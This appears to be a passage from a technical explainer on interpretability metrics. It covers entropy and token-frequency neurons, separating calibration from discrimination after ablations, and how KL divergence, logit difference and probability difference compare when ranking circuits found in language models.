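High confidence is justified on repeated text because attention heads called induction heads can find the first occurrence of a passage and predict the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100-token passages, each immediately repeated. Loss and entropy fell sharply in the second half, while the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

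They then clipped the neurons in the second half by resetting any activation above its first-half average to that average. Clipping neuron 11.2378 (layer 11, neuron 2378) reduced the entropy by up to 70%. The reduction was at most 20% with natural repetitions of six tokens in web text, so the 70% figure comes from an unusually favourable setting.

The neuron appears to respond to the induction heads. Its activation dropped considerably when the researchers forced one of these heads to attend only to the first token. Disabling two more heads brought the activation close to its level in the first half of the text.

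On ordinary web text, this neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model confidently predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", but the text continues differently. The neuron is active there and reduces the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B shows the same pattern.

### Signed and absolute changes in loss

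The neuron raises the loss at some positions and lowers it at others, so the average change can be close to zero. Stolfo and colleagues averaged absolute changes, which cannot cancel.

Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the neuron reduces the favourite's lead from 4 logits to 2.2. The favourite's probability is 0.90 with the neuron and 0.98 without it. Ablating the neuron lowers the loss by 0.087 nats when the favourite comes next and raises it by 1.716 nats when the other token does. The averages depend on how often the favourite is right:

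| Favourite is right | Average signed change | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | +0.093 | 0.250 |
| 95% of the time | +0.003 | 0.169 |
| 99% of the time | −0.069 | 0.103 |

In the middle row, the model is somewhat underconfident with the neuron and somewhat overconfident without it. The two errors increase the loss by about the same amount, so the signed average is close to zero even though the neuron changes the model's confidence. KL(P‖Q) is 0.093 nats in all three rows because it doesn't depend on which token occurs.

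Cancellation is likely in a trained model, because training adjusts confidence until small changes no longer reduce the average loss. Let zᵢ be the clean logits and suppose that an ablation multiplies all of them by β. For β close to 1,

change in entropy ≈ −(β − 1) Var_P(z)

change in loss ≈ (β − 1)(mean_P(z) − z_y) + ½(β − 1)² Var_P(z)

where mean_P(z) and Var_P(z) weight each token by its clean probability and y is the token that occurs. If no temperature would improve the clean model, the first term of the loss formula averages to zero over the text. The average loss then changes with the square of β − 1, while entropy changes in proportion to β − 1. For example, if the variance averages 2, multiplying every logit by 1.05 lowers the entropy by about 0.1 nats but raises the average loss by only 0.0025.

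Any disturbance makes the absolute average positive, even one that only adds noise, so it helps to compare the result with that for random neurons, as Stolfo and colleagues do. The absolute average also can't show whether a neuron helps the model. Reporting it with the signed average shows how much the neuron changes the loss at individual positions and how much of that change cancels out.

### Token frequency neurons

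Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change confidence in a different way. When a model is unsure what comes next, it can reasonably fall back on predicting each token according to its overall frequency. In Pythia-410M, whose training text is public, predictions with higher entropy tended to be closer to these frequencies.

Token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. They were identified by comparing an ordinary ablation of a neuron with one that kept the logits' component along this frequency direction fixed. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B, changes along this direction accounted for about 60% of the effect of the strongest such neurons.

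Neuron 23.417 in Pythia-410M moves the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies when it is active. Surprisingly, it does so by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

Adding a multiple of each token's log frequency to its logit can change the ranking of tokens, unlike a change of temperature. For example, if "the" is 1,000 times as common as "Mary", adding a tenth of each token's log frequency raises the logit of "the" by 0.69 relative to that of "Mary", which doubles the probability of "the" relative to "Mary". If "Mary" was only slightly ahead, "the" becomes the top prediction.

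### Models without layer normalisation

If entropy neurons work through the final normalisation, they should have no effect in a model that lacks it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the varying scale s in each normalisation step with a fixed average, one step at a time, and fine-tuned the model between replacements. On a filtered set of documents, the final models' loss was 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than that of the best comparison model.

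Replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages reduced the entropy by more than 3% but changed the cross-entropy by only 0.1%. The effects disappeared in a version of the model fine-tuned with its normalisation removed, and were smaller than in the original in a version that had the same fine-tuning but kept its normalisation. In the model without normalisation, the three neurons still had large weights and still wrote to directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores. This is strong evidence, at least in GPT-2, that entropy neurons change the model's confidence through normalisation.

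The original model's average entropy was 2.86 nats, so 3% of it is about 0.09 nats, while 0.1% of its loss is about 0.0025 nats. These are close to the figures in the example where every logit grew by 5%. Baroni and colleagues take the small change in cross-entropy as a sign that the neurons have little influence on which tokens the model predicts. But the average loss could also barely change because increases on some tokens cancel decreases on others, so the ranking needs a separate check, such as how often the top token changes.

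Removing the normalisation also made GPT-2 Medium overconfident. Its entropy fell to 2.53 nats, and its expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the lower ECE as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Losing the entropy neurons doesn't fully explain this. Ablating three entropy neurons in the fine-tuned GPT-2 Small that kept its normalisation lowered its entropy to that of the model without normalisation, but their losses still differed by about 0.06 nats.

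Direct logit attribution can be inaccurate because it holds s fixed. Across attention heads in the original GPT-2 small, its estimates of the effect on the correct token's logit were off by 49% of the average true effect, but they were exact in the model without normalisation. Attribution patching, which estimates the effects of patches from gradients, was no more accurate without normalisation, so its errors probably come from other parts of the network.

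### Ranking and discrimination

Entropy neurons don't preserve the ranking of tokens perfectly. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Unmodified Phi-1.5 answers "English", but it answers "Japanese" when 12 entropy neurons are ablated.

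Ablating these neurons rarely made a model switch to the false answer. When Phi-1.5 originally gave the answer it had learned in training, ablation made it copy the false one in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random sets of neurons. When it originally gave neither answer, it switched to the false one in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% for random sets. In Llama-3-8B, ablation caused this second kind of switch in 6.2% of cases. The unembedding matrix removes most, but not all, of what these neurons write, so their small direct effect on the logits could change which token ranks first when two are almost tied.

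An ablation can reduce discrimination without changing the ranking of tokens, because confidence is part of the forecast. Suppose two kinds of context are equally common, and each has two possible next tokens. The model's top-ranked token is correct 90% of the time in the first kind and 60% of the time in the second, and the clean model assigns it those probabilities. One ablation halves every logit, while another makes the model equally confident in both kinds of context.

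| | Clean run | Every logit halved | Equal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the favourite | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.75 and 0.55 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Log loss | 0.499 | 0.538 | 0.562 |
| Log loss after the best temperature change | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.562 |

The top-ranked token is the same in every column. Doubling the logits fully reverses the damage from the first ablation. After the second, changing the temperature cannot reduce the loss, because the predicted probability of 0.75 already matches the overall frequency. The model has lost the information about which contexts are more predictable, so the entire increase in loss comes from poorer discrimination.

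Mean ablation of an entropy neuron could resemble the second case more than the first, because it removes the neuron's variation between contexts. That variation is large for neuron 11.2378 because it is much more active on repeated text. The label "confidence neurons" therefore doesn't show whether ablating these components harms calibration or discrimination, but a researcher can find out by recalibrating the ablated model.

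### Recalibrating after an intervention

The binned formulas for calibration and discrimination require forecasts that repeat, and a distribution over 50,000 tokens almost never does. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, provide a way around this. They prove that, for any proper loss and any number of outcomes,

refinement error = min over g of Loss(g(Q))

calibration error = Loss(Q) − min over g of Loss(g(Q))

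where g can be any function that maps one predictive distribution to another. The calibration error is the earlier reliability term. The refinement error, the loss left after the best possible remapping, equals the uncertainty term minus the resolution term, so a rise in refinement error is a loss of discrimination.

Searching over all possible functions would overfit any finite sample, so Berta and colleagues restrict g to temperature scaling. This raises every probability to a power β and rescales the results to sum to 1, which is the same as multiplying the logits by β.

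Applied to an intervention, the procedure would be:

1. Divide the text into two sets of documents, and run the clean and intervened models on both.
2. On the first set, find the β that minimises the cross-entropy of the intervened model. Find a separate β for the clean model.
3. On the second set, measure both models' cross-entropy before and after applying their own β.
4. For each model, count the loss removed as calibration error and the loss left as refinement error. Then subtract the clean model's figures from the intervened model's.

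Here is an invented example:

| | Clean run | Intervened run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.00 | 3.20 | +0.20 |
| Removed by recalibration | 0.02 | 0.16 | +0.14 |
| Left after recalibration | 2.98 | 3.04 | +0.06 |

The intervention raised the loss by 0.20 nats, 0.14 from worse calibration and 0.06 from worse discrimination. The loss that remains after recalibration also includes the unavoidable uncertainty about the next token, but this is the same in both runs and cancels in the last column. We recalibrate the clean model too because it may also be miscalibrated. Recalibrating only the intervened model would credit it with an improvement that the clean model could also have had.

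Finding the β that minimizes cross-entropy takes little extra computation and needs only the logits from runs the researcher has already done. Cross-entropy is a convex function of β, so Berta and colleagues find the minimum by repeatedly halving an interval until they reach the point where the derivative is zero.

The earlier split of KL(P‖Q) for a yes-or-no event can be extended to the full vocabulary using the same steps. The researcher finds the β that brings Q closest to P, and the resulting drop in KL is the part due to a uniform change in confidence.

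Each intervention needs its own temperature. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) fitted a temperature on undamaged images and applied it unchanged to degraded ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell substantially in most conditions, for example from 0.107 to 0.002 under mild image compression, but it rose from 0.650 to 0.756 for severely darkened images. An intervention on activations could change a model's confidence just as unpredictably.

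### When one temperature is enough

Berta and colleagues prove that rescaling by a single temperature removes all the calibration error in a simplified setting. The setting has two equally common classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, and a linear model that separates the classes at least partly in the right direction. The length of the model's weight vector determines its confidence, and the vector's direction determines how well the model discriminates between the classes. Rescaling the vector therefore corrects the confidence without affecting discrimination.

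Next-token prediction is very different from classification with two equally common classes. If the classes are not equally common, the proof also requires a constant shift, and with more than two classes it requires a matrix that mixes all the logits. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this matrix would have 2.5 billion entries, far too many to fit on a small held-out sample.

If a single temperature can't correct all the miscalibration, the procedure counts the rest as a loss of discrimination, so with enough text the calibration figure is a lower bound. For example, ablating a token frequency neuron shifts common tokens relative to rare ones, which no temperature can undo. Adding a second parameter that multiplies each token's log frequency would correct the average shift and is unlikely to overfit. If fitting both parameters removes much more loss than fitting temperature alone, the single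 temperature was too restrictive.

The remapping can use only the predictive distribution Q. For example, it could set a different temperature when Q has high entropy, but it can't use the fact that the text is repeating unless that fact is visible in Q. Otherwise it would give the model back information that the intervention removed.

Temperature scaling also can't reverse a ranking, because β can't be negative. If an intervention swapped a model's answers, as in the earlier example with reversed forecasts, the best β would be zero, which makes every token equally likely. Most of the damage would count as a loss of discrimination, as with isotonic regression.

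A few extreme errors can also determine the fitted temperature. The version of GPT-2 XL without normalisation had an average loss of 130 nats on 10,000 unfiltered documents, but a median loss of 1.09. Three documents containing characters missing from the fine-tuning text caused nearly all of the difference, with losses above a million nats on some tokens. A temperature fitted to this text would flatten every prediction to reduce those few losses. Repeating the procedure with the Brier score, which has an upper limit, would reveal the problem.

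Berta and colleagues tested their estimator by using it to decide when to stop training image classifiers and models for 196 tabular datasets. Calibration and refinement errors were often lowest at different times during training, and stopping based on refinement error generally gave a lower final loss on the larger datasets. These results support using the estimator in practice, but not specifically for language models under intervention.

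Other researchers estimate calibration error without first fitting a remapping. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) introduces estimators for classification with many classes and a method for comparing estimators of squared calibration error. A simpler option is to check only whether the top token's probability matches how often that token is correct, but this ignores the rest of the vocabulary.

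### How existing studies measure confidence

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply the full split into calibration and discrimination to activation patching or steering (adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour). Some studies apply it to language models without intervening on them. For example, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses Murphy's formula to evaluate models' ratings of their own performance.

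The closest study of interventions is *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which identifies components that inflate the confidence a model states in words, then changes their activations. It reports ECE and the Brier score before and after, and compares the interventions with temperature scaling and other recalibration methods. One intervention subtracts an "overconfidence direction" at varying strengths. ECE improves up to a strength of about 0.5 to 0.6 and then gets worse, which the paper attributes to the loss of useful confidence signals. ECE can't confirm this explanation because it doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The Brier score reflects discrimination through its resolution term, but subtracting ECE from the score wouldn't isolate that term, because ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy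 and the Brier score's reliability term averages the squared gaps.

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) steers models along a direction associated with correct answers and reports gains in accuracy and calibration. The higher accuracy suggests steering did more than adjust confidence. But accuracy doesn't change when a model becomes equally confident on easy and hard questions, as in the earlier example.

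*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) shows that calibration error can be misleading by itself. The paper compares methods for scoring a model's confidence in its answers. The method with the highest resolution, 0.064, had a reliability error of 0.07, higher than that of some other methods. Ranking the methods by ECE would have favored one that was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though recalibration can often fix a large reliability error.

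*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) separates two kinds of damage from an ablation. Replacing an activation removes information, and the replacement value can also mislead later components, which the paper calls spoofing. To minimise spoofing, the paper replaces the activation with the constant that gives the lowest loss. This adjusts the input to the rest of the model, whereas recalibration adjusts the model's output. The two corrections should be similar for an entropy neuron, because the choice of constant mostly sets the model's overall confidence. They could be very different for an attention head in an early layer, where a misleading value can change the model's answers in ways that no temperature could correct.

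## Whether different measures pick the same circuit

A search for a circuit usually produces several candidates, and researchers keep the one with the best score. If KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all favoured the same candidate, the choice of measure would matter little. Zhang and Nanda showed that measures can disagree about single components, but that finding may not apply to whole circuits, whose scores also depend on what replaces the rest of the model.

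In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested three measures on fourteen tasks. Four tasks (indirect objects, greater-than, Python documentation and acronyms) use language models trained on ordinary text. The other ten use small models from InterpBench, a benchmark of models that each contain a circuit specified in advance.

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues edited the published or specified circuit for each task instead of searching for new ones. They replaced some of its connections (or attention heads, for acronyms) with the same number from elsewhere in the model, swapping anywhere from a single connection to three-quarters of the circuit. All circuits for a task were therefore the same size, so none could do better just by keeping more of the model. Most tasks had 180 edited circuits, giving 16,110 pairs per task.

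They scored each circuit on 100 prompts, computing all three measures from the same runs. Where a task has several correct or wrong answers, logit difference averages the logits in each group and probability difference adds up the probabilities. Then they ran the circuits on 100 new prompts and counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model, including when the full model was wrong. On greater-than, they counted correct years instead. A measure misranks a pair of circuits if it gives the better score to the one with lower agreement.

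With activations from other prompts replacing everything outside the circuit, which the paper calls resampling, KL misranked 3.7% of pairs, logit difference 6.1% and probability difference 5.2%. These averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Task | KL | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 6.1% | 2.9% | 9.8% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 9.2% | 2.7% |
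| Python documentation | 5.6% | 6.3% | 52.9% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| Ten InterpBench tasks | 3.1% | 6.2% | 1.6% |

No measure is best on every task. More than half of the pairs that probability difference misranked come from the documentation task. Without that task, its misranking rate would be 2.5%, the lowest of the three measures. A likely cause is that the published documentation circuit is poor, matching the full model on only 34% of answers. If a circuit gives the wrong variable names more probability than the right one, its probability difference is negative. Damage that scatters the probability over unrelated words then raises the score toward zero.

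Probability difference probably does well on the greater-than task because it is so similar to the test used for that task. Both depend on whether the circuit favours years after the starting year.

### Circuits found by automated methods

Geng and colleagues then compared circuits found by four search methods: ACDC, attribution patching, the integrated-gradients version of attribution patching, and Edge-SP, which learns by gradient descent which connections to keep. They ran each method 30 times on each task and cut all 1,680 resulting circuits to the size of the reference circuit. The study also compared each found circuit with the published or specified one, but the rates below are for pairs of circuits that the same method found for the same task.

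On the four pretrained-model tasks, the share of pairs misranked was 18.0% with KL, 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with probability difference. The rate varied more between search methods than between measures. With KL, it ranged from 13.2% for Edge-SP to 24.4% for the integrated-gradients method. In the InterpBench models, logit difference did much worse than the other measures, at 21.7% compared with 8.7% for KL and 7.4% for probability difference.

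These rates are higher than in the first experiment partly because the circuits are more alike. The edited circuits for indirect objects had an average agreement of 99% after one swap and 48% after three-quarters of the connections had changed, so many pairs were easy to rank. Among circuits with one swap, KL misranked 26% of pairs, compared with 6.1% of all pairs for that task. A misranking rate therefore depends on the set of circuits as much as on the measure, so we can't apply it to a new set.

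### Answer agreement is also a measure

Geng and colleagues call the circuit with higher agreement the better one. But agreement has the same weaknesses as accuracy, because it changes only when an answer flips.

For example, suppose there are two possible answers and two prompts. The full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.90 on the first prompt and 0.55 on the second. One circuit gives 0.60 on both, so it agrees with the model both times, and its average KL is 0.116 nats. Another gives 0.90 and 0.45, so it agrees only once, but its average KL is 0.010 nats. The second circuit is better by KL but worse by agreement. Most researchers would say the second circuit reproduces the model more closely, so this reversal would count against KL in the experiment even though KL arguably gave the right result.

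KL also covers the whole vocabulary. On a typical indirect-object prompt, where the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.49 and "John" 0.014, a circuit can make the two names equally likely with a KL of about 0.29 nats. If one circuit reverses the names' ranking on five percentage points more prompts than another, those reversals may add only 0.014 nats to its average KL. A modest difference in how the circuits predict unrelated words could outweigh that.

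The other two measures also differ from agreement in having no target to match. A circuit with a logit difference of 5 on 90% of prompts and −1 on the rest averages 4.4. It scores higher than a circuit that matches the full model's 3.56 on every prompt, despite giving the wrong name on a tenth of them. The two measures also reward correct answers, whereas agreement on most of the tasks rewards a circuit for repeating the model's mistakes.

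Sampling error is another problem. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 test prompts with three different sets of replacement activations. On a task with one answer per prompt, that makes 300 answers, so one flipped answer changes agreement by 0.33 percentage points. Among the automatically found circuits in pretrained models, the median gap in agreement for the pairs that KL misranked was 0.67 points, or two answers in 300. Suppose two circuits differ on six answers, with one matching the full model on four of them and the other on two. Two equally good circuits would split six answers at least that unevenly 69% of the time. It would help to know how often two sets of 100 prompts rank a pair of circuits differently by agreement. If that rate were close to 18%, KL's rankings would be about as accurate as this test can detect.

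Large reversals are harder to dismiss. A gap of five points is 15 answers in 300, and on the indirect-object task the full model's lead is usually big enough that a circuit must change the logits a lot to flip an answer. Such reversals are uncommon with resampling. Of the 959 pairs of automatically found circuits that KL misranked in pretrained models, 36 had a gap of at least five points, which is 0.7% of all the pairs compared. Among the edited circuits for the same four tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs had a gap that large, also 0.7% of all the pairs compared.

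### Changing the replacement activations

The measures agree much less with the test when zeros or averages replace the activations outside the circuit. The circuits and their agreement figures are the same in every row below.

| Replacement | Edited, all tasks: KL | Logit difference | Probability difference | Found automatically, pretrained models: KL | Logit difference | Probability difference |
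|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other prompts | 3.7% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 18.0% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Averages | 8.3% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 27.6% | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| Zeros | 33.0% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 41.2% | 38.2% | 39.9% |

For the automatically found circuits, switching measures changes the misranking rate by at most 3.4 percentage points, while replacing activations with zeros instead of activations from other prompts raises it by more than 20. The effect of using zeros can be even larger on individual tasks. On greater-than, KL's rate for edited circuits rises from 4.4% to 53.4%. On indirect objects, logit difference has the lowest rate of the three measures, 2.9%, when the activations come from other prompts, but with zeros it misranks 79% of pairs, which is worse than choosing at random.

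The gaps in agreement are also larger with zeros. KL misranks 21% of all pairs of edited circuits in the pretrained models by at least five points, compared with 0.7% with resampling. Gaps this large plainly involve more than one or two flipped answers.

But the comparison favours scores that use resampling over those that use zeros, because Geng and colleagues always measured agreement by resampling too, replacing activations with ones from other prompts. If they had used zeros instead, the scores with resampling might have had the highest misranking rates. The table shows that the choice of replacement strongly affects which circuit looks best, but not that activations from other prompts are the right choice.

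### Restoring the full model's activations

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings partly to context distortion, the change in what a circuit's components receive when everything around them is replaced. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that KL had misranked on both sets of prompts, with an average gap in agreement of 3.4 points. A search method had found both circuits in 53 of the pairs, and the other 47 each included the published or specified circuit. They then restored the full model's activations at some of the connections outside the circuits and recalculated KL.

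For each pair, they tried up to 50 selections of connections, ten at each of five sizes. The largest selections restored the outside inputs to 80% of the eligible components, and the smallest to 5%. They counted a pair as a success if a single selection made KL favour the circuit with higher agreement on both sets of prompts. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had originally used activations from other prompts. At the smallest size, they succeeded for 60 pairs, typically by restoring 17 connections into one component.

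The test shows that KL's ranking of two circuits can depend on a few replaced inputs. It is weaker evidence that restoration corrects an error, because with 50 attempts, at least one will often succeed by luck. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of reversing the ranking, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. The attempts weren't independent, and requiring success on new prompts rules out selections that work only on the first set. But a selection that happens to help one circuit more than the other would probably do so on both sets.

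The experiment had no matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same search to pairs that KL had ranked correctly. If restoration reversed most of those too, it would be changing the rankings without making them more accurate. Geng and colleagues did not measure agreement again with the restored activations, so we don't know whether the circuit with higher agreement would still have ranked higher on that measure. They describe restoration as a diagnostic test, not a new way to score circuits, because the restored activations can carry information that a circuit wouldn't compute itself.

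### KL and circuit error side by side

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied how much circuits vary when the search uses slightly different data or settings. They used attribution patching and its variants on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. They report both KL and circuit error, the share of prompts where the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Circuit error is one minus answer agreement, so the study is a second comparison between KL and agreement.

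The paper reports that circuit error and KL are highly correlated, and the averages for different tasks mostly support this. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, circuit error was 0.21 on greater-than, 0.69 on indirect objects and 0.75 on matching verbs to their subjects, and KL rose in the same order. But almost any two measures of damage would rank tasks this different in the same order, and choosing between circuits for one task is harder.

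Circuit error and KL can move in opposite directions on a single task. For GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, average circuit error was 0.11 when the searches used resampled versions of one dataset and 0.01 when they used paraphrased prompts. Yet average KL was about 35 times as high with the paraphrased prompts. This isn't a clean comparison, because the prompts changed as well as the circuits, but the correlation between the two measures clearly doesn't hold everywhere.

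The KL figures are hard to interpret. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the indirect-object circuits changed 69% of answers with an average KL of only 0.000009. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL that small in nats would mean that no token's probability changed by more than about 0.2 percentage points on average, which could hardly change most of the answers. The software may have divided each KL by the vocabulary size. Multiplying by Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens gives 1.2 nats, a much more plausible value. For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, the reported KL is exactly zero although 6 to 8% of answers changed. Rescaling can't explain that, because a KL of zero means identical predictions, which would give identical answers.

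Méloux and colleagues also found very different circuits with the same scores. They ran seven versions of the search on the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Five of the resulting circuits had a circuit error of 0.20 and the same KL to two digits, but they contained between 10 and 23 connections. Their overlap with a typical circuit (the number of connections in both divided by the number in either) ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. If such different circuits can have the same KL and circuit error, we can't use agreement between the two metrics to identify which connections the model uses.

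Scores this similar may also mean that the chosen connections have little effect on the output, so the score depends mostly on the activations that replace everything else. When the search used a different kind of average for those replacements, circuit error doubled to 0.41 and KL rose about ninefold.

### Measures from inside the model

KL, logit difference and probability difference all come from the same logits, so a measure taken from inside the model could provide a more independent check. *Weight Patching* includes one. The study copies the weights of single attention heads and neurons from an instruction-tuned model into its base version, to find which ones carry the ability to follow instructions such as writing in capital letters. KL compares the patched model's predictions with the instruction-tuned model's, and the internal measure is a projection onto a direction associated with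 the instruction. The two measures highlighted similar components.

This match is encouraging because the measures are taken from different parts of the model. However, the comparison covers only the later layers, and the study describes the patterns only as "qualitatively similar", so the highest-ranked components could still differ. An overlap figure would be more informative. The study gives one for a different comparison, between exact weight patching and a faster gradient estimate, which share about two-thirds of their top 20 heads.

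Changing the intervention made a bigger difference here too. On the capital-letters task, the researchers compared weight patching with activation patching, using the same internal measure for both. Activation patching mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons, while weight patching mainly identified neurons in early layers. The top-ranked components had limited overlap. The researchers argue that the two interventions find different stages of the same process, in which early neurons supply a signal that the middle-layer heads collect and pass on. If they are right, the disagreement doesn't come from an error in either method.

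### A KL measure that ranked two models the wrong way round

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) uses KL to test whether a model's answer depends on its chain-of-thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, or comes directly from the question. One of the paper's measures is the KL between the model's normal answer distribution and its distribution when the answer tokens can't attend to the reasoning. A large value should mean that the answer depends on the reasoning.

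To check the measure, the researchers compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on science questions containing a hint, using only cases where the hint changed the answer. Four other language models judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases for Qwen and 54.3% for DeepSeek. KL showed a statistically significant difference in the opposite direction, with Qwen's answers changing less when access to the reasoning was removed. Significance here shows only that the models differ on the quantity measured, which may not be the quantity the researchers meant to measure.

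Three other measures ranked the models as expected. One is how uncertain a separate model is about the answer after reading only the reasoning. The other two use gradients, one to estimate how much the answer depends on the question and the other to estimate how much it depends on the reasoning. These two aren't independent, because they are shares of the same total, so when one rises, the other usually falls.

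One possible reason for KL's failure is that it depends on how confident a model is without its reasoning. If the normal answer is almost certain, KL is roughly the negative log of the probability the model gives that answer once the reasoning is removed. Suppose two models both change their answer, but one still gives the original a probability of 0.2 and the other only 0.001. The KL is about 1.6 nats for the first and 6.9 for the second, although both needed the reasoning to reach the original answer. Jia and colleagues found a related problem with a second KL measure, which removes access to the question instead. In a model they had trained to repair code, this measure depended strongly on how uncertain the model was about its answer.

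Here too, the outside test may measure something else. A model could mention the hint in its reasoning and still take the answer directly from the question. The paper distinguishes whether the reasoning captures the relevant information from whether the model uses it. Qwen could do better on the first and worse on the second, in which case KL would be right. With only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would also have an even chance of putting them in the expected order. The result is a good reason not to compare models by this KL alone, but it doesn't establish that the other measures are valid.

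### How much agreement between measures adds

Geng and colleagues counted the pairs in which the circuit with lower agreement scored better on all three of their measures. Across the three kinds of replacement, this happened in 1,354 of the 15,948 comparisons between automatically found circuits in pretrained models, and the gap was at least five percentage points in 144 of those. Among edited circuits in the same models, it happened in 5,809 of 151,605 comparisons, and the gap was at least five points in 2,378 of those.

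We can calculate from their counts how reliable a unanimous result is. The table leaves out pairs with equal answer agreement, and "wrong" means contrary to answer agreement.

| Circuits | KL is wrong | All three measures agree | Wrong when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, pretrained models | 19% | 57% | 7% |
| Edited, InterpBench | 16% | 81% | 4% |
| Found automatically, pretrained models | 34% | 49% | 21% |
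| Found automatically, InterpBench | 27% | 53% | 20% |

Agreement among the three measures makes a result more reliable, but much less so for the circuits that search methods produce. In pretrained models, it reduces the error rate for those circuits from 34% to 21%. If the measures made their errors independently, they would be wrong only about 12% of the time when they all agreed. The errors aren't independent because all three scores come from the same runs, with the same prompts and replacement activations. If an unsuitable replacement disrupts one circuit more than another, the difference will probably affect all three scores.

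Agreement is therefore more informative when the measures could have failed for different reasons. Repeating one measure with a different kind of replacement, or on new prompts, tests whether the result depends on those choices, which adding a second measure to the same runs can't do. Comparing an output measure with an internal one, as *Weight Patching* did, also tests something new. Rescaling KL against a fixed baseline adds no evidence, because it leaves the ranking of circuits unchanged.

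It also matters whether the measures could have disagreed. For the automatically found InterpBench circuits, no measure misranked the pair in any of 30,134 comparisons, but misranking was possible in only 13,004 of them. In the other 17,130, the two circuits had equal answer agreement.

Researchers can often find out why measures disagree. In 1,709 comparisons between automatically found circuits in pretrained models, KL was the only one of the three measures to favour the circuit with lower agreement. Recomputing KL over only the possible answers would show whether the circuits differ in how they divide probability among those answers or in what they predict for the rest of the vocabulary.
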